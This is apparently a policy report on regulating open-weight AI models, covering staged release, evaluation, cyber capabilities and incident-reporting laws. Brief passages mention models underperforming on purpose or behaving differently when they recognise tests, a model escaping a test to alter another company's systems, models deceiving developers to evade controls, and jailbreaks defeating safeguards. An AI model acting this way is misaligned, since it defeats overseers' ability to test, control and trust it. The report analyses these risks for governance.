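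Other results are also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The same paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

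In tests for misuse, the main worry is that a model might deliberately underperform. Worst-case testing probably reduces this problem, because testers train the model to do as well as it can at the dangerous task. Whether the model recognizes that it is being tested matters more in tests for accidents, which try to predict how an unmodified model will behave when it detects no sign of a test. Testers with access to the weights can at least look for signs of this recognition inside the model and try to suppress them. A regulator should therefore ask for the weights, even though testing a model over a network is easier to arrange.

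### Marginal risk and the case for a lower threshold

After estimating the worst case, a regulator has to decide how much capability is too much. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for hosted models. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at serious misuse, while published weights stop none. If people made the same number of attempts with each, the open model would cause ten times as much harm. To keep the expected harm equal, the regulator would have to set the limit on harm per successful attempt one-tenth as high for open models as for hosted ones. Open release also helps defenders, which would narrow the difference.

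Considering marginal risk, which depends on what is already available elsewhere, can instead favor release. It contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because on most biology tests at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and would apply lighter checks to models well below the frontier.

The result of a pre-release test depends on what testers compare the model with. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, for misuse and tested rival open models as released, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Comparisons with closed models can instead understate an open model's danger, because testers usually switch off the closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability, while criminals normally face those safeguards. An open model that looks weaker than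 the best closed models on such a test could still give criminals more help than they can get from any hosted service.

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that small increments add up. On a 100-point risk scale where 50 is unacceptable, a rule might allow any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model. Starting from 20, ten releases could reach 50 without any developer breaking the rule. Competitors could take turns, each citing the other's last model as the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

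One solution is to combine a marginal test with a fixed ceiling. A developer could argue that its model adds little to what is already available, but only if the model is below the ceiling. The ceiling would work best if governments set it before any open model reached it. Once someone abroad had published a model above the ceiling, enforcing it at home would still hold back law-abiding developers but would reduce the danger much less.

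### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

A ceiling can be set in advance because closed models usually develop a capability before open ones do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the delay in cybersecurity is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

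AISI compared two recent open models with older closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It also got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model, cost $1.19 per attempt but did not get as far.

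AISI considers the longer estimate weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. The institute may also have slightly overestimated the delay, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and AISI cautions that it does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A regulator can still use it for planning: if a closed model shows an alarming new cybersecurity ability, there may be only about half a year to decide what to do about open models that have it and to repair the most vulnerable systems.

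A particular release can leave much less time for testing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results on July 23. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the best US models but above GLM-5.2. In the same kind of simulated attack AISI used for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

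Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its ability rests on a single set of 41 tasks. The simulated network also had no active defenders. The assessment is good evidence that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network when someone told it to and gave it initial access. The assessment could not establish the worst case, because the testers did not report trying to make the model more capable by fine-tuning it.

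### The US review and its exemption for open models

The United States has a scheme for examining advanced models before release, but it reportedly leaves out the ones that nobody can recall. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review within 60 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, set out how it should work:

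1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release.
4. The developer then releases the model to selected "trusted partners" before it reaches the general public.

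The order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence or permit for publishing a model. Levi and colleagues note that companies that do not take part may still find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

In early August, an official described the resulting framework as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed it to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt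 lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption may be temporary. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao Ya (2026) cited two people who attended as saying that the government would not test open-weight models "for now".

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and Conner reported the same in mid-October. No one appears to have announced its publication by early December 2026, so the account of the exemption still depends on people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

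If the reports are accurate, the government reviews models that their developers can still correct after release but exempts those whose problems must be fixed before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observes that the exemption also appears to cover the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. There are practical reasons for the exemption, since a voluntary American scheme has little influence over a developer in Beijing and a slow review could burden small open-source companies more than large ones.

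But the exemption may not help those companies. Some told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers also had little chance to see the framework in advance, and that a coalition from the left and the right has called for its publication. A voluntary worst-case test with published methods and a firm deadline would be more useful to these developers than an exemption whose terms they cannot read.

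### Is review pointless if people can remove the safeguards?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that open models should not be exempt from testing. A common argument for exempting them is that testing achieves nothing, because after a reviewer confirms that a model refuses dangerous requests, a criminal can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, and use a version that no reviewer has seen. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. In his view, the possibility that someone will remove a safety feature is no reason to leave it out.

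The comparison with closed models is weaker than he suggests. Someone who fine-tunes a hosted model must go through the provider, which can inspect the training data, watch the results and close the account. Someone who trains another model on a closed model's answers needs many answers and considerable skill. An attacker with open weights needs nobody's cooperation. If a review only checked whether the model refuses harmful requests, its critics would be largely right about deliberate misuse.

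A worst-case review tests whether a model would be too dangerous without its safeguards. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before measuring its capabilities, so an attacker who later did the same would not invalidate the result. The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to do this kind of review before release.

MacCarthy has a stronger argument about accidents, which can happen even when nobody tampers with the model. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of an error by the company running the test, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing that version from the checks its predecessor needed merely because Meta chose to release it differently. Most people who download a model probably don't want to make it more dangerous, so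 a test of the unmodified version is relevant to them, as well as to strangers whose systems the model might damage by mistake.

MacCarthy accepts that a review needs consequences, and he would ban models that fail. That would require enforcing a ban on published weights, which many people think is impossible. But a review could be useful even if the government had no power to stop a release. If testers found that a forthcoming open model could exploit a common type of software flaw, they could warn the people responsible for vulnerable systems and give them time to fix the flaw before the weights became public.

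## Staged and restricted release

Warning defenders about a model helps only if the warning reaches them before attackers can use the model. Developers can give defenders that time with a staged release, which at first keeps the model on servers where someone can monitor its use and shut the model off.

### Five degrees of access

The narrowest option is to let vetted testers use the model on the developer's servers or in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can experiment without obtaining the weights. The developer can read every prompt and learns what skilled people can get the model to do. If the developer lets testers fine-tune a copy inside the sandbox, it also learns how a modified version might behave. It can end access by closing the accounts, though testers keep whatever they have saved. This stage can fail because the testers are few and the developer chose them, or because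 an outsider gets a tester's login.

Hosted access with identity checks is open to any customer who can prove who they are. The provider now sees ordinary use, including mistakes that no tester thought of, and it can trace misuse to a verified customer and block them within minutes. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that access keys can leak and that attackers can use an interface to steal information about the model. The provider cannot recover that information by closing an account.

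A third option is to let only approved users download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP, an American repository of genetic data, and the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with researchers trusted to keep it secure. An approval process is technically easy to set up. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, reproduces an application form for partners of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Visitors log in, apply and wait for someone to review the request. The owner of such a page can refuse new applicants but cannot delete copies that approved users have already downloaded. After the download, the developer learns only what users choose to report.

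Approved users can also pass the weights on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to take. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients has a probability *q* of leaking the file in a year, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

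If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 40% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. To keep it below 10% with 200 recipients, each recipient's yearly chance of a leak would have to be no more than about one in 1,900. A developer can put a different fingerprint in each copy, which may reveal who leaked it and so discourage carelessness, but this does not remove a leaked copy from circulation.

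Sealed hardware would allow wider distribution, because people would hold the weights only in encrypted form. An approved chip would request a key, decrypt the weights in a protected area and run the model there, without giving the machine's owner a usable file. The developer would learn which chips requested keys and how often, but not necessarily what anyone did with the model. If keys expired, the developer could cut off a user by declining to renew one. Customers who want to work offline would then have to accept regular interruptions or receive long-lasting keys, which would weaken the developer's control. If one user extracted the decrypted weights, the protection would fail for everyone. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of encryption promising but report that it has not yet been shown to work for the most advanced models, so no regulator could rely on it now.

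After full publication, the developer has only the indirect signals described earlier, such as download counts, and cannot revoke access for people who already have a copy.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Organisations that could use the model for defence got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and more than 40 other groups that maintain critical software, according to Particle News. Classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's documentation. The lack of blocking suits defenders, who often need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is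 real, but it also means that a partner with bad intentions could have finished an attack before anyone intervened.

On the first day of the restricted release, a small group on the chat service Discord guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests that its own monitoring may not have caught it. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Because the group had reached a service rather than the model file, Anthropic could shut it out once the company knew how it got in.

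The programme seems to have achieved a good deal despite the breach. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that general access would require highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic then judged Fable 5's classifiers good enough for a public release in June, shortly before the jailbreak and the government directive. It still reserves the less restricted Mythos models for vetted organisations.

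### GLM-5.3, from partners to public weights

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went through several of these stages in two weeks. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced the model but withheld its weights.

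Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice. They write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, that wider access and an API followed, and that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai co-wrote this account of its own conduct. Its only cited source is the company's August 14 statement, which could describe Z.ai's plans but not confirm that the company had carried them out.

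Independent reports support the order of events. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes the partner programme and the planned two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API while the weights were still unavailable. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by August 28. These accounts do not show how good the checks were. Tse and colleagues do not report what the partners found, what Z.ai changed as a result, or what finding would have stopped publication.

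The schedule gives some reason for doubt. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the partners had finished their work, and the weights appeared exactly two weeks after the launch. KIberblick reports that the company missed its announced date, but it cannot have missed by much. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main model. That may have been harmless if Flash was much weaker at hacking, but otherwise the delay gave less protection than it seemed to.

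Most of the outside evidence arrived after publication:

- On September 17, 20 days after the weights came out, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, though about four months behind the leading US systems.
- On September 29, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its findings call for some caution.
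- In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and had refused none of the offensive tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes the tests.
- On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

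Irregular's result makes Anthropic's harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint. Testers can usually check for refusals and simple jailbreaks on a hosted model, so a longer supervised stage could probably have produced much of this evidence while Z.ai could still act on it. The US and UK institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its planned release.

### How much time a delay buys

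A delay helps defenders more if they can repair their systems quickly. Suppose they fix half of the remaining known flaws every 60 days, a rate chosen only for illustration. During Z.ai's two-week delay, they would fix 15% of the flaws. In the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, they would fix 81%.

GLM-5.3 is a reasonable comparison for Mythos because the two models were close on at least one important measure. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. The interval between the two models also fits AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months. Anthropic could keep its own model closed indefinitely, but the head start this gave defenders lasted only until another company published a similar model.

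Z.ai offered defenders other help besides two weeks' notice. eWeek reports that it launched a public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 open-source projects. According to Axios, open-source maintainers could also ask for a GLM model to scan their code. Both measures help people who never get access to the model, though maintainers still have to find time to write the fixes.

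### The three zones and the tiered proposal

The framework that praises the GLM-5.3 release would put such a decision into one of three zones. Tse and colleagues define them as follows:

- A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions that others may make from it, including ones without safeguards. The developer can publish the weights with documentation, basic safety measures and a way to receive reports of problems.
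- It is in the yellow zone if the risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and the sites that host the model. The options include staged release, access for vetted researchers, access for particular uses, and an API while the developer considers publishing the weights.
- It is in the red zone if it crosses a red line, such as a level of help with biological weapons that the developer has defined as unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

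The boundaries between zones depend on a combined judgement about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst, and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining these factors and accept that developers may reach different conclusions about the same model. That flexibility is sensible when one country has well-defended hospitals and another does not, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer chose the wrong zone.

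The definition of the green zone covers versions of a model without safeguards, so a developer cannot move a model from yellow to green by spending two weeks teaching it to refuse more requests. The model could move if testing showed that it was less capable than the developer feared, if defenders repaired the systems it could attack, or if another company published an equally capable model, which would lower the marginal risk. GLM-5.3 could have qualified on one of these grounds, but Tse and colleagues' account does not establish that it did.

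Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system in *Beyond the Binary*, but they describe the tiers in less detail and focus more on who sets them. Most models would remain open. Models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value would be available only to verified researchers, as downloads or in sandboxes. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Government institutes such as AISI would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

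The case for shared thresholds is that one developer's caution does not bind others. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recall in their essay *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Evidence for each step

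Neither proposal specifies how much evidence a developer needs before it widens access. It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. The table shows how this could work.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| From vetted testers to identified hosted customers | Skilled attackers rarely get past the safeguards, and the provider has shown in a drill that it can find and close a misused account quickly | The provider can withdraw access, so moderate evidence is enough |
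| From hosted access to approved downloads | Testers have fine-tuned a copy to measure its worst case, and someone independent has inspected each recipient's security | One leak can make the model public |
| From approved downloads to sealed weights for a wider group | Independent specialists with the chips in their hands have failed to extract the weights or a key | One successful extraction can make the model public |
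| From any restricted stage to full publication | The worst case stays below a ceiling that a regulator set beforehand, and owners of the most exposed systems have had time to repair them | Nobody can reverse it |

A developer that lets many approved users download a model should apply nearly the same standard as it would for full publication, because at least one of them will probably leak the file. It can release a more dangerous model if the only recipients are, for example, five well-secured laboratories.

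The developer should also commit to the conditions before the stage begins, including the result that would make it stop. Otherwise, as commercial pressure grows with each week of waiting, almost any finding can seem good enough. A fixed earliest date is useful because defenders then know the minimum time they have, but reaching that date is not evidence that the model is safe to publish.

### Whether supervised use predicts later use

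Even a well-run supervised stage can be misleading, because its users differ from those who get access later. Vetted partners have reputations to protect, and people planning serious misuse tend to avoid any hosted service that keeps records.

Suppose identified customers misuse a hosted model in one request out of 100,000. After publication, people who had avoided the identity check account for 1% of all requests, and one in 100 of theirs is misuse. The overall rate is then

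0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or 11 in 100,000. Misuse is eleven times as common as the supervised stage suggested, although the original customers have not changed at all. A longer stage with the same customers would measure their rate more precisely without revealing anything about the newcomers. The figures are invented, but a small group of determined users could have this effect on any model.

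The model changes too, as people modify it and connect it to better tools. Outside testers who fine-tune a copy in a sandbox can discover some of this in advance, but their tests, like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, cannot cover methods not yet invented.

Some findings from a supervised stage still apply after publication. If a partner shows that the model can break into a particular kind of network, the published model will be able to do so too. Accidents among ordinary users are also likely to recur in unmodified copies. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, and a company that downloads the model should expect the same fault. A supervised stage, like a pre-release test, is therefore better at uncovering reasons not to publish than at showing that publication is safe.

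### Gatekeeping, cost and unequal access

Restricted release lets a private company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology firms. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to such capabilities. After its expansion, the programme included about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those Anthropic expected to need access.

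In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A repair to a widely used browser protects everyone who installs the update, so it made sense to begin with the firms that could reach the most people. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security, according to Particle News. These are good reasons to start with a short list, but they do not justify letting the developer choose the members for long. A regulator could require published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and a right to appeal.

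An access list can also leave out someone who urgently needs help. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. This is a strong argument for having capable open models. A partner programme that monitored use without blocking requests could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the emergency or could get approval within hours.

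Staging also costs money. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that access programmes need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, which a large company can afford more easily than a university group. Exempting models well below the frontier would spare most small developers these costs, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier. If a small group does build a powerful model, a public institute could run the sandbox and check applicants' identities so that the group would not need its own hosting business.

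Publishing the weights does not give everyone equal access. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory even in a reduced form, far more than an ordinary computer has. A hospital without specialised hardware may benefit more from subsidised hosted access than from weights it cannot run. But hosted access works poorly for researchers who need to examine the weights and for governments that fear another country will cut off their access. These groups would have to rely on approved downloads, which could leak, or on open models that are some months behind.

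## Duties to monitor and report incidents

In industries such as carmaking and medical devices, governments require companies to report what goes wrong with their products after sale. Several AI laws now contain such duties. Most of these duties fall on the developer, who can carry them out for a hosted model but has little information about how the model is used when people run the weights privately.

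### From an incident to a response

Suppose a clinic uses an app built on a downloaded model to decide how urgently patients need care. The app tells a man having a heart attack to rest at home, and he dies. A reporting duty leads to a response only if several things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the error. The clinic knows the outcome, and the app's maker can look up the answer if it keeps logs. The model's developer sees neither.
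2. They recognise it as an incident that the law covers. A death is hard to miss, but the staff may blame the way the man described his symptoms.
3. The deadline starts to run. Most laws count from the moment a company learns of the incident, so a company that never learns of it is never late.
4. The report reaches an authority that can compare it with others. One death may look like bad luck until three other clinics report the same mistake.
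5. The authority does something about it. It can make the app's maker correct or withdraw the app, but other apps built on the same weights will keep the fault unless their makers hear about it.

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how knowledge of a model's uses and harms is spread along the supply chain. Hosts know which applications use the model, the developers of those applications know how people use them, and users and the people affected know what harm resulted. A duty on only one of these groups therefore yields only part of this information. Stein and Dunlop add that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow a report.

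### High-risk systems in the European Union

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. In the example, the app's maker is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

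Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" about the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This duty to look for problems goes further than passing on complaints. Much of the data has to come from deployers. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and keep its logs for at least six months, though only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

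A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider to report such an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then has to investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days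 to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing the product.

These articles mostly put the duty on someone who can observe how the system is used. A company that builds a triage app from downloaded weights can keep logs and talk to its customers, regardless of what the developer of the weights knows. But the articles do not cover uses outside the high-risk category, such as a fraudster's private chatbot. People who run a model at home also have no duties as deployers, because the definition of "deployer" excludes "personal non-professional activity".

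The articles also have no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### General-purpose models and the open-source exemptions

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that developers publish on Hugging Face and other companies build into products. These have applied since August 2025. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights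 and the number of tokens in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1 405B is therefore nearly four times over the European threshold. It is well below the 10²⁶ that American laws use.

Developers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55, which contains this duty, makes no exception for open weights. Article 2 separately exempts complete AI systems under open-source licences from the Act, unless they are "placed on the market or put into service" for a high-risk use. A volunteer who publishes a triage tool for clinics could therefore face the same duties as a company.

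The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

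To find incidents, the Code suggests reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and making it easy for other companies and users to report problems. A developer of open weights can do all of this, but it would be relying on the same indirect signals as a regulator, with the same gaps. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open weights after release. The Code instead encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling those who build on the model about its risks. This priority is sensible, but it means the Code calls for the least information about the models that nobody can recall.

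These duties are even harder to apply to modified copies. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a minute fraction of this, so a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored copy has no duty under these rules to track what happens to it. It is also unclear how far the original developer's duty extends to a version that it did not make and may not know about.

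### California and New York

California was the first US state to pass a safety law specifically for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

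The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them or modification of them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

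Little of this describes what is likely to go wrong with published weights. Theft is not a relevant risk when anyone may download the file, and a developer is unlikely to catch a model deceiving it when the model is running on someone else's computer. The remaining incidents are catastrophes and deadly losses of control, which the developer would probably learn about from the news. The death of the man in the clinic would not count as either, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and the app's owner controlled it throughout.

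SB 53 requires the most regular reporting on developers' internal use of frontier models, which is the use they can observe best. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from this use. The California Legislature also required a channel for the public to report incidents. For open-weight models, this channel may be more useful than the developer's duty to report, because a hospital or a bank could report an attack that the developer never saw.

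New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a shorter deadline. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

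The "reasonable belief" test is better than one that requires discovery or proof, because a company cannot delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation. But the duty to report still depends on the company learning the facts, and the test does not require it to look for them.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would replace much of this state legislation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A month earlier, they released a draft of a much broader bill, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the act still in committee in early September, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its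 sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill borrows New York's test and 72-hour deadline, and reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, since theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody got hurt. Members of the public could also report incidents, but the Under Secretary "shall review" each report from a developer and only "may review" those from the public. This looks like the wrong priority for open-weight models, since outsiders will often know more than the developer.

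The bill has no exemption for open models. Deploying a model includes making it available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing its weights. If the model was previously available only as a hosted service, publishing the weights could count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's catastrophic risks before or at the time of release. This may be the bill's most useful provision for open weights, because it produces information while the developer can still decide not to release them.

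Three tiers of duties depend on a developer's size:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would report incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
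- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation. It would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks adequately.

The annual auditors would be entitled to access the company's records, systems and staff, and the company could not make their fee depend on the result. They could find out whether the company had ignored warnings about a published model, but they would have no right to inspect copies of the model held by anyone else.

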